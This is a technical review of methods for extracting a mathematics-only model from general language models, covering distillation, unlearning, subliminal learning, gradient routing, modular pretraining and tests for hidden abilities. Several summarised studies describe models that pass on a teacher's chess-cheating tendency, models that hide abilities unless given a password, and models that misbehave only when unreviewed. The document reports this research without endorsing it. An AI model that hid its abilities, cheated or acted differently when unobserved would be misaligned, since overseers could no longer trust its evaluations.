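Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether training on mathematics makes a pretrained student forget everything else. If it did, the student's starting point would matter less. They used Qwen3-14B-Base, a general model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They trained one copy by distillation through text, which is supervised training on correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B. They trained another on the same problems by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers and no teacher.

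| Test | Before | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Health-care exams | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
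| Spotting invented claims | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Reinforcement learning improved every result, so it did not remove any of the non-mathematical abilities tested. Supervised training harmed some abilities, mainly conversation and instruction-following. But it raised the science score even though the model trained only on mathematics, giving a chance-corrected retention of about 1.8.

Some of these changes probably reflect how the models answer more than what they know. The jump in planning suggests that the base model often failed to give a usable answer before training. The near-zero scores after supervised training suggest that this training caused similar failures. Tests of spotting invented claims usually ask for a yes or a no, so a model that had lost this skill could still score well above 2.3% by guessing.

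Huan and colleagues found a similar difference between the two kinds of training in more than 20 existing reasoning models. Reinforcement learning also changed the models' internal activations and next-token probabilities less than supervised training did. This makes sense because reinforcement learning trains a model on solutions it already tends to write, while supervised training pushes it toward another model's text. Supervised training is therefore better for exclusion, but it removes the wrong things from a pretrained student.

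### Two students with the same behaviour

Even perfect imitation of a model that lacks an ability does not remove that ability from a pretrained student. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed this with small models that were supposed to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division:

1. They trained a reference model on all four operations, as equations and word problems, mixed with English text.
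2. They trained a clean model in the same way, but replaced multiplication and division with more English.
3. They trained two students to match the clean model's output probabilities. One started as a copy of the reference model and the other from random weights.
4. They trained both students and the clean model on multiplication and division for 500 steps. They repeated this with ten learning rates and recorded the best result at each point.

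After step 3, both students matched the clean model almost perfectly. In step 4, the copy of the reference model regained multiplication and division quickly, while the randomly initialized student learned them about as slowly as the clean model. The same happened with models meant to keep English and lose Korean. So the students' weights differed greatly even though their outputs after step 3 were similar.

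The text in step 3 included multiplication problems with their answers. The students did not learn the answers, because the loss compared their predictions with those of the clean model, which had never learned to multiply. A student trained directly on the same text would have learned multiplication.

Normally no clean model exists, since training one means filtering all the data and starting again. Lee and colleagues therefore tried teachers in which they had only suppressed the unwanted ability. One method, MaxEnt, trains a model to spread its probabilities evenly over all tokens when it sees a multiplication or division problem. Ten training steps reduced accuracy on those problems from 87% to 1.3%, and on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%. The suppressed model relearned multiplication and division quickly. But when they distilled it into a student with random weights, the student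 relearned them much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a clean model. Distillation worked less well with a teacher produced by another method, which had 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division.

Training a new student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and then repairing it by distillation. They call this UNDO, for "Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs". The damaged weights are

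θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

where N is a set of random weights, β sets the strength of the noise, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to replace. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a random value of −0.20 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.20) = 0.188. Setting both α and β to 1 gives a completely random start. The suppressed model then serves as the teacher until the damaged copy has recovered at least 95% of its performance on the wanted task, or has gone through the training data once.

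Damaging the model more made the removed skills harder to relearn but required more repair. Removal of Korean became noticeably more durable at α = 0.2, while removal of multiplication and division required an α of at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80% as much compute as retraining. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The compute comparison excludes training the original model.

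The arithmetic result matters for mathematics because the wanted and unwanted skills overlap heavily, using the same digits and the same kind of word problem. In Llama3-8B they also share many neurons, so an engineer who prunes such a model has to decide which shared neurons to keep. A student model that starts from random weights can develop new components for addition alone, so the overlap in the teacher matters less.

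However, the arithmetic models had only about 300 million parameters and the language models about 100 million. The numbers went up to 50 in addition and subtraction and up to 20 in multiplication, so a model could memorise the products. A strong reasoner is a harder case because, if it had lost multiplication but could still add and follow a definition, it could work out 7 × 8 by repeated addition.

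UNDO was less impressive in its one test on a larger model, when Lee and colleagues used it to remove knowledge related to biological weapons and hacking from Gemma-2-2B. The model relearned this knowledge more slowly, but its accuracy on general academic questions fell by almost 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained too little, since they distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

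Extraction may not need the suppression step. If the student starts from random weights and is trained only on the teacher's mathematical output, it cannot learn the teacher's answers about chemistry, assuming that output carries no other information.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

That assumption can fail. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that have no apparent connection to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard experiment. The experimenter tells a teacher that it loves cats and has it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes everything except numbers. A student trained on the lists then often names the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues also obtained the effect with worked solutions to grade-school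 mathematics problems. That teacher had been trained to behave badly, and the student picked up some of the bad behaviour even though the researchers had removed the wrong solutions.

Abilities can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the teacher, to predict the output of a small random neural network that turns four numbers into four others. This function could not have appeared in the model's earlier training data, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it well. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered everyday requests, and a filter removed all digits and any words from the original task. A second copy, the student, was trained on this text and the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position. Its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's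 outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula fitted to the correct answers. A student trained on the text alone learned to answer with four numbers, but not the correct ones.

Other abilities and habits transferred without the probabilities. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on everyday answers from a teacher that was good at this task. Answers from an unmodified teacher made no difference in a similar test.

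Dubiński and colleagues also transferred tendencies that a developer would want to exclude. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with a man's name. In another test, a teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. A student trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Hidden tendencies like these could pass to a mathematics student even if its training data contained no unsuitable text.

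Training the small model to match the general model's token probabilities is probably riskier than training it on text the general model generates. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) points out that full probabilities can carry more information about hidden traits than sampled tokens do. But using full probabilities also makes distillation more efficient.

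The usual explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights θ₀. Suppose that acquiring the trait changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, its output then differs from that of the original model by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student starts at θ₀ and takes one training step of size η to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's output, its weights change by

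ηJᵀJΔ

To see whether this moves the student toward the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so a small step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, its J is different and the argument no longer holds. In line with this, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

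Later experiments show that shared starting weights strengthen the effect but are not necessary for it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models that differed only in their initial weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They gave teachers a preference for an animal, trained students on the teachers' number lists, and counted how often a student was more likely than every control student to name the animal. The table shows results for Pythia models with 160 million parameters, except in the last row, which pairs Pythia with OLMo, another model family.

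| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| the same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| neither, and different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Most transfers between different models were weak, but a few were strong. The largest increase between Pythia models with different initial weights and data order was 61 points. Within the OLMo family, students that shared only the pretraining text with their teacher did slightly better than students that shared only the initial weights.

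Text that carries meaning can also transfer traits between model families. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that a simple set of concise answers passed a bias from one family to another, and that none of the defences the researchers tried reliably detected the bias in the data. Written solutions to mathematics problems contain much more language than number lists, so they may also allow this kind of transfer.

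Studies disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and that it depended heavily on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt began with the same instructions as in training, but in 12.9% when those instructions were missing. The original model did so in 8.9%. But Tang and colleagues got the effect when training all the weights, so it can't be only a product of LoRA.

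The safest student for extraction seems to be one that starts from random weights and has a different architecture from its teacher. It is somewhat reassuring that Lee and colleagues' suppressed teachers, which still contained multiplication, passed on little of it to students with random weights. Limite started from random weights and has an unusual architecture, but it learned from its teacher's 32 most likely tokens, as the students in the random-network experiment did. Prignano and colleagues did not test whether it had picked up anything besides mathematics.

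## Retraining so that mathematics sits in separable modules

An engineer could also train a new network from scratch on mathematics alone. If mathematics proves hard to learn without other subjects, the engineer could instead train on all subjects and control which weights learn from which text, so that deleting some of the weights later removes whole subjects.

### Training on mathematics alone

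The clearest evidence that narrow training can fail comes from a parity experiment by Michaud and colleagues. When the training data included both a 16-bit task and its four-bit parts, 27 of 40 small networks learned the 16-bit task, but none did when trained on that task alone. The 16 bits were among 64 input bits, so each network had to learn which positions mattered. Four extra control bits indicated which four-bit task to do, and all four were turned on for the 16-bit task.

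Parity is hard to learn because a network that tracks 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than guessing. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Once a network has learned the four small parities, it just has to combine them. For example, if three groups are odd and one is even, the total is odd. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer works out the small parities and the second combines them. Networks with two hidden layers did learn much faster than networks with one. But 19 networks with a single hidden layer also succeeded, so the mixed data must help in some other way too.

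The data that helped consisted of parts of the hard task. By analogy, a model may have to learn arithmetic before it can solve competition problems, but the experiment gives no reason to think it has to learn chemistry. Michaud and colleagues also point out that narrow training works well in some fields. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to train on a library of text.

AlphaGeometry was an early success of narrow training in mathematics. Its developers generated 100 million synthetic theorems by working backward from random diagrams and trained a transformer on them from scratch, according to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026). A symbolic engine does the deductions, and the transformer suggests a new point for the diagram when the engine gets stuck. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. Geometry suits this approach unusually well because a program can produce as much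 training data as anyone wants and the transformer needs no English. Even so, AlphaGeometry 2 switched to a language model based on Gemini. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that developers of other mathematical language models typically adapt general ones too.

Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*. They trained four sizes of the Qwen2.5 architecture on 3.2 million mathematics questions with long worked solutions, for about 100 billion tokens. One version of each started from random weights, and another started from Qwen's weights, which had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens of general text. A third started from random weights and was trained on 10 billion tokens of general web text before the mathematics. The table shows average accuracy on four recent competitions.

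| Parameters | Random weights | Brief general training first | Full general training first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.7% | 18.8% | 38.8% |
| 3 billion | 24.9% | 30.1% | 45.9% |
| 7 billion | 27.1% | 39.2% | 47.9% |
| 14 billion | 29.0% | 42.2% | 44.8% |

Mathematics alone is thus enough to produce a fairly capable solver. The 7-billion-parameter model that started from random weights also scored 79.5% on the easier MATH-500 test, against 93.6% for its fully pretrained counterpart. But without general text, a model nearly ten times larger gained only four points on the competitions. With 10 billion tokens of web text, the largest model made up most of its deficit. Hassid and colleagues think the web text helped by giving the network better starting weights and some basic English, since they added no mathematics to that text. If they are right, a mathematics-only model may need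 only a small, carefully chosen amount of general text. Limite, which reached much higher scores with 1 billion parameters, took about a third of its pretraining text from web pages.

Hassid and colleagues also tested the mathematics models on programming. The models that started from random weights did poorly, but so did the fully pretrained models after the same mathematical training. Qwen's general training had surely taught the pretrained models some programming, so a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. The fact that the models that started from random weights never trained on programming text is stronger evidence that they lack it. However, their training data consisted of solutions of a type that developers often generate with general models, so this kind of narrow training may still depend on a general model.

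Nobody has shown that narrow training can match the best general models on research mathematics. Hassid and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, which they say requires a model that can already produce some correct solutions. They also warn that competition mathematics and programming favour narrow training because these subjects need little world knowledge.

### Controlling where a network learns

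Modular training tries to keep the benefits of broad data. In ordinary training, the gradient of the loss determines how much each weight changes, so a sentence about viruses can alter any weight in the network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of these changes, depending on what the example is about. The gradient travels backward through the network from the loss, and for each example they multiply it by a number α on every connection:

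g(v) = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ · g(u) · ∂u/∂v

Here v is a component, the sum runs over the components u that use its output, and g is the gradient that reaches each component. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If α is 0 on a connection, no gradient from the example flows back through it, although the signal still passes forward. With zeros in the right places, text about viruses changes only the neurons the engineer has reserved for it, which the engineer can delete after training.

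The reserved part also tends to pick up related material that nobody labelled. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and confined what it learned from predicting the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. The words that ended up most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They call this absorption, and argue that once the reserved part contains a useful feature, it also helps to predict related text. The errors on that text shrink, so training does less to push the rest of the network to learn the same feature.

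They tried the method on virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing only 20 words and word fragments, such as "influenza" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons made the model worse in general, including at predicting ordinary web text, so they retrained it on web text for 32 steps. They then trained it on two virology examples. Its loss on virology was still 0.182 above the original model's, compared with 0.032 on web text. The virology figure hardly changed when they excluded the 20 routed items, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words. But the initial damage shows that the rest of the network depended on the reserved neurons.

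Selective gradient masking deals with that dependence during training. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer of a 254-million-parameter model. They trained it on English Wikipedia and tried to confine biology, which made up 3.7% of the text, to the reserved parts.

| Text | Parts that run | Weights that change |
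|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | the whole network | the reserved ones |
| Labelled as another subject | everything except the reserved parts | all the others |
| Unlabelled | the whole network | all |

Because the reserved parts are switched off for some of the other text, the network learns to work without them. After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved weights to zero and fine-tuned the model on a mixture of biology and other articles. The model needed 350 steps to predict biology text as well as a model trained on all the articles. A model whose biology had been suppressed with RMU, a method that corrupts a trained model's internal representation of a subject, needed only 50. Models that had never trained on the biology articles needed 325 steps, or 350 if their training data also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment.

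The method slowed learning of other subjects by about 5 or 6%. The resulting model was also slightly worse overall, which may explain some of its resistance. Shilov and colleagues found that in the later stages of fine-tuning, it behaved like a similarly weakened model that had never trained on the biology articles.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much the other weights learn from unlabelled text by removing Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish children's stories. When 144 million tokens of Spanish lacked labels, the model after removal retained as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage fell as they increased the model's size from 8 to 64 million parameters. These models are tiny by current standards, and they were too weak for tests of dangerous knowledge, so the researchers measured only loss.

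### GRAM: a core with removable modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects and much larger models. Their method is called GRAM, for "gradient-routed auxiliary modules". The aim is to train one model and give different users different parts of it, so that a vaccine laboratory could have the virology and the public could not. GRAM works as follows:

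1. Divide the training text into a large core set and several small auxiliary sets. In the main experiment, the core is educational web text, general scientific papers and code. The auxiliary subjects are virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stands in for a company's private code.
2. Give every layer a normal MLP, the core MLP, and add a module for each auxiliary subject. Each module is a second MLP a tenth as wide. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are switched on.
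3. For a batch of core text, switch on the core MLP and update all the core weights, which include the attention heads and the embeddings. In one batch out of five, also switch on and update a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without it.
4. For a batch of virology, switch on the core MLP and the virology module. Always update the module, but update the core weights only half the time.
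5. After training, delete the modules for the subjects that a given user should not have.

The core therefore learns some virology directly, a deliberate compromise. When Roland and colleagues never let auxiliary text update the core, separation was better but the abilities they wanted to keep got weaker.

They express the results as a compute ratio, which compares a model M with a baseline B, an ordinary model that trained on all the text:

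CR(M, D) = s(M, D) / s(B, D)

D is the test text for one subject, and s is the number of training steps the baseline needed to reach a given model's final loss on that text. If the baseline trained for 20,000 steps and another model predicts virology papers only as well as the baseline did after 12,000, that model's compute ratio is 0.6. Loss falls quickly early in training, largely because the network is learning English, so even a model trained without virology papers gets a ratio well above zero. A ratio of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the model has kept 60% of the baseline's virology. It is more useful to compare the ratio with that of a filtered baseline, a model of the same kind trained without the unwanted text.

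The first test used a model with 26 million parameters and children's stories on 48 topics, four of which (such as meetings with aliens) were in modules. The table gives average compute ratios for versions that keep the core and at most one module. Fine-tuning used 128 short passages from each removed topic. MaxEnt is the method Lee and colleagues used to suppress multiplication and division in a finished model.

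| Method | Core topics | Kept topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered baselines | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM comes very close to the filtered baselines, while MaxEnt's effect almost disappears after fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues found the same pattern with the dual-use subjects in an 800-million-parameter model. Training five filtered baselines took five times as much compute as training one model with GRAM.

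They then trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more text for larger models, and compared versions that kept only the core and virology. GRAM stayed close to the filtered baseline at every size. For both, the compute ratio for the removed subjects fell as the models grew, while core performance stayed near that of the baseline trained on everything. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which apply to any subject, while large models also learn facts and methods found only in text about the subject itself.

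Larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, but the test got relatively easier to pass because the attacker always had about half a million tokens per removed subject, a shrinking fraction of what the baseline had trained on. The results for 2 and 5 billion parameters come from single runs. At 5 billion, GRAM's virology score was higher than intended because Roland and colleagues had changed how they combined gradients without adjusting another setting to match.

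Labels for training text are never complete, so Roland and colleagues removed half of them in an experiment with 400 million parameters. On unlabelled text, GRAM switches on and updates the whole network. With filtering, unlabelled text has to be treated as core text, so the filtered model trained on half of the virology, cybersecurity and other auxiliary material. Its compute ratio for the removed subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM after all four modules were deleted. GRAM's core performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. Absorption would explain the difference, but Roland and colleagues have not tested this directly.

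Separate modules can also be trained after general training. Roland and colleagues trained a model on core text alone, froze it, and then trained a small LoRA correction for each auxiliary subject. With full labels, this method did about as well as GRAM, but performance got worse when they switched on several corrections together. With half the labels missing, the method's ratio for removed subjects was also 0.85. They did not test how instruction tuning or reinforcement learning affects GRAM's separation, and models that are strong at mathematical reasoning go through a great deal of both.

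### Mathematics needs the core

GRAM and selective gradient masking remove a narrow subject and keep a general core, so neither produces a model that keeps only mathematics and discards that core.

A mathematics module added to GRAM would learn to supplement a core MLP that is always on, and it would read a residual stream that the core's embeddings and attention heads write to. Without the core, the module has no input to work on, much like the math-specific weights that Christ and colleagues found in dense models. With the core, it may do mathematics well, but the core also contains knowledge of history, programming and general science. Leaving out modules for virology and cybersecurity would still produce something useful, a general model without those specific dangers, but extraction was meant to remove dangers that nobody had identified in advance.

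The engineer could instead make mathematics the core and put every other subject in a removable module. Roland and colleagues did not try this. Their auxiliary subjects made up 1% of the text in the experiments with real data and at most 20% in those with stories, whereas here the non-mathematical subjects would make up most of the text. The core would also need some ordinary English, because it would have to read the problems.

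A mathematical core would have to benefit from the other subjects without learning them. Otherwise, the engineer could train on mathematics alone. In GRAM, this depends on how often auxiliary text updates the core. When Roland and colleagues raised that frequency from never to always in the story experiments, the core's compute ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97, but the ratio for the removed topics rose from 0.69 to 0.89. So the core gained from the extra text largely by learning more of what the engineer wanted to remove. Stories about different topics share most of their language, so these results may overstate the problem for subjects as different as mathematics and virology. The experiment with missing labels is more encouraging. GRAM's core performance was better than a perfectly filtered model's (0.96 against 0.92), probably because the core had learned from auxiliary text, yet most of what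 was specific to the auxiliary subjects seems to have gone into the modules.

Some subjects will be hard to classify as either mathematics or non-mathematics. GRAM's cybersecurity set, for example, includes papers on cryptography that contain a good deal of mathematics. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible by any method when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap too much.

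DEMix, an older design by Gururangan and colleagues, comes closer to what a mathematics-only model requires, because it has no common core MLP. Each subject has its own expert in every layer, all experts are the same size, and only one runs at a time. A mathematics expert would work without the others, although it would still use attention heads and embeddings trained on every subject. In the story experiments, DEMix's compute ratio was 0.25 on the core topics and 0.18 on the kept ones, far below every other method.

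Roland and colleagues attribute DEMix's low scores to the missing core, because each expert has to learn basic English for itself and an expert for a rare topic has too little text to do so. That explains the scores on the kept topics better than those on the core topics, since the core expert trained on 44 of the 48 topics. The equal sizes of the experts may matter more for the core topics, because DEMix doesn't give the core a larger MLP. Mathematics is a much bigger subject than one topic in a story collection. Hassid and colleagues had 100 billion tokens of it, enough to train whole networks from random weights, so a DEMix expert for mathematics might do far better than these scores suggest. It would still probably lose whatever an MLP gains from training on other subjects.

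DEMix also depends heavily on complete labels. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove stories that mention forests or trees, and found that DEMix failed whenever some of those stories lacked labels. The expert for ordinary stories trained on the unlabelled ones and learned about forests itself, because the forest expert wasn't running alongside it, as absorption requires.

### Letting each document choose its experts

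EMO, a mixture-of-experts model, needs no subject labels. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, start from the observation that the words of a document are usually about the same subject. An ordinary router picks experts separately for each token, so a page of algebra may use nearly all of them. EMO adds a restriction during training:

1. Run the router on every token of a document and average the probabilities it gives to each expert.
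2. Keep the d experts with the highest averages as the document's pool. The number d is random, anywhere from 8 to all of them, so that the model learns to work with pools of any size.
3. Let each token choose its experts only from the pool.
4. Balance the use of experts over many documents at once. Balancing within a few documents would push each of them to use every expert and undo the restriction.

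In EMO, documents on similar subjects come to use the same experts. When Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by the experts they used, EMO's groups matched subjects such as health or US politics, whereas an ordinary model's groups matched word types such as prepositions. The subjects separated most clearly in the later layers but very little in the early ones.

The test model has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active for each token, and 128 experts per layer. It was trained on a trillion tokens. To extract a subject, Wang and colleagues ranked the experts by how much weight the router gave them on a few examples, kept the highest-ranked and deleted the rest. With a quarter of the experts left, EMO lost about 1 percentage point on academic questions in the chosen subject, and with an eighth it lost about 3. An ordinary model with the same architecture and data lost about 10 points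 with a quarter left and 15 with an eighth. Choosing the experts with EASY-EP did not fix the ordinary model's losses and made little difference to EMO.

The models scored low even before these losses. The full EMO model got 42.8% on MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, and the quarter-size versions averaged 41.4%, so chance-corrected retention (R) is 0.92. If the ordinary model dropped 10 points from its 42.4%, its R would be only 0.43.

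EMO is also very weak at mathematics. The full model solved 12.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 13.9% for the ordinary model. The table shows the results after Wang and colleagues chose experts for GSM8K and then fine-tuned the remaining model on GSM8K's training problems.

| Experts kept per layer | GSM8K | GSM8K after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 12.0% | 27.8% |
| 32 | 11.7% | 27.5% |
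| 16 | 12.2% | 28.3% |
| 8 | 6.9% | 23.3% |

EMO can keep all of its grade-school mathematics ability with only an eighth of its experts, but the full model was weak at grade-school mathematics to begin with. Competition problems need long solutions, which pruning usually damages first. It is still unknown whether keeping an eighth of a strong reasoning model's experts, chosen for mathematics, would work as well.

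Wang and colleagues did not test the mathematics versions on other subjects, so they have shown that a small set of EMO's experts can handle mathematics, but not that such a set lacks other abilities. Their closest test used the leftover category of MMLU, which mixes miscellaneous subjects. In models trained on less text, small sets of EMO experts chosen for this category did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch, although small sets had matched or beaten such models on specific subjects. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that abilities are localised in groups of experts. The result suggests that a small group can't cover everything, but it doesn't show how much biology a group chosen for mathematics would retain. The weights are public, so testing this would take little effort.

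The result may be mixed. Different kinds of web page use sets of experts that overlap much less in EMO than in an ordinary model, which should help exclude other subjects. But every extracted version keeps the attention heads, the embeddings and one shared expert per layer. These parts have all trained on every subject, and EMO's training does nothing to limit the knowledge of biology they store. Gradient routing could in principle limit what they learn, but it would require labels again.

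Branch-Train-MiX (2024) and FlexOlmo (2025) instead divide the training text into fixed subjects such as mathematics and biomedicine, train a separate expert on each, and merge the experts into one model. Wang and colleagues say that this lets groups of experts run alone but limits overall performance. Separate training also doesn't guarantee a narrow expert. In Branch-Train-MiX, each expert starts as a copy of the same general model, so a mathematics expert may still contain much of that model's general knowledge.

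Most of these methods require training a new model from scratch, which takes a lot of compute when a source model already exists. Wang and colleagues also tried a method that needs less. They took the ordinary model after it had trained on a trillion tokens and applied EMO's restriction only during a final 50 billion, about a twentieth of the original training. The resulting model scored 38.8% on MMLU with a quarter of its experts and 42.3% with all of them, so R was 0.80. That is lower than EMO's 0.92 but about twice the ordinary model's R. On GSM8K, its score fell from 13.0% to 11.3%. A developer with a strong mixture-of-experts reasoner could try the same method, though the final training would also have to preserve the long solutions that make the model good at mathematics.

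## Testing whether an ability is gone or hidden

A low score on a biology test can mean that the extracted model has lost its biology, that it has the knowledge but doesn't use it when asked, or that it writes unusable answers. Extraction succeeds only in the first case. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) sets a demanding standard, under which a model has truly forgotten something if it behaves like one trained from scratch without the material. Checking this takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to begin with weaker tests and continue only while the model passes:

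1. Ask direct questions in the unwanted subjects.
2. Improve the prompts and add worked examples.
3. Supply the missing facts in the prompt.
4. Fine-tune the model on an unwanted subject and measure how fast the ability returns. This is a relearning test.
5. Repeat the relearning test on a filtered baseline and on a randomly initialised model of the same size.

A model passes a test if the unwanted ability does not appear.

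### Direct questions

The questions should cover harmless subjects as well as dangerous ones, because extraction is supposed to remove everything except mathematics. Multiple-choice tests need some care because a model can guess some answers without knowing the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of biology related to weapons. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they didn't show the model the options and measured the probability it assigned to each answer.

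A test's wording can also affect whether it detects hidden knowledge. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small models invented facts, then applied several unlearning methods, which try to remove knowledge from a finished model. For comparison, they retrained models without those facts. Some unlearned models matched the retrained ones on the wordings used in training. But on reworded versions, their loss averaged 2.82 nats below the level for facts a model had never learned. This gap is large because each nat multiplies the probability of the right text by about 2.7.

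A model that passes gives no useful answers to ordinary questions. It may still have the knowledge and be failing to answer them for other reasons.

### Separating broken output from lost ability

Pruned reasoning models often fail because they never finish answering. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) reports that removing three-quarters of a model's experts raised the share of problems on which it got stuck in a loop by 36.7 percentage points and lowered the share it solved by 30.0 points.

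In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined this failure in models with half or more of their weights set to zero, including a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table covers competition problems that the unpruned model had solved.

| Weights zeroed | Right | Finished but wrong | Never finished | Right, among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
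| 50% | 91.7% | 4.5% | 3.8% | 95.3% |
| 60% | 77.8% | 5.4% | 16.8% | 93.5% |

Nearly all the extra failures at 60% are unfinished answers. The last column somewhat overstates a damaged model's ability, because the problems it finishes may be the easier ones. Searching the unfinished solutions also helps. At 60%, 41.4% of them already contained the right answer, typically about an eighth of the way through.

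Allowing longer answers is a poor remedy, because a pruned model can finish more solutions without getting many more right. With half the weights zeroed, quadrupling the token limit on the 2025 AIME cut the share of unfinished solutions from 42.5% to 12.5% but left accuracy almost unchanged. A better test is to give the pruned model a correct solution written by the original model and see whether it predicts the end of the reasoning at the same point. At that point, the model with 60% of its weights zeroed gave the end-of-reasoning marker a probability of more than 92%. With 70% zeroed, the probability was about 4%, so the heavier pruning had damaged the ability to stop as well.

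The same checks apply to a mathematics model that fails at chemistry. For factual questions, an experimenter can compare the probabilities the model assigns to right and wrong answers instead of having it write one, as O'Brien and colleagues did. When the model does write answers, it helps to mark them both strictly and leniently. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) reports that zeroing about 16,000 parameters of a Qwen3 model greatly improved its GSM8K score under strict marking but barely changed it under lenient marking. The strict-marking gain apparently came from a change in the format of the answers.

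If the output is still broken, the experimenter can fine-tune the model on mathematics, with no chemistry in the training data, until it writes complete answers, then ask the chemistry questions again. If the score jumps, the model still had the ability and the broken output was hiding it. A score that stays at chance is better evidence that the ability is gone than the score before fine-tuning was.

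### Better prompts and worked examples

A model can also write fluently and still conceal what it can do. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to reveal certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring out those abilities without it. They found that fine-tuning worked best. Putting worked examples in the prompt and writing the first words of the model's answer for it both did fairly well, but altering the model's activations was ineffective.

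The natural next step for an extracted model is therefore to give it worked examples. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 questions with answers. Examples are especially useful after pruning because they show the model the expected format. If the model tends to refuse requests, the experimenter should first remove that tendency. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes prompting such a "helpful-only" model as one of two common ways to bring out abilities. The other is fine-tuning on the dangerous task.

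If a model shows no sign of an ability when tested, that result covers only the prompts that the testers tried. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to behave badly only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting attacks without that trigger brought out the bad behaviour about as often in ordinary control models as in the five trained models.

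### Supplying the missing facts

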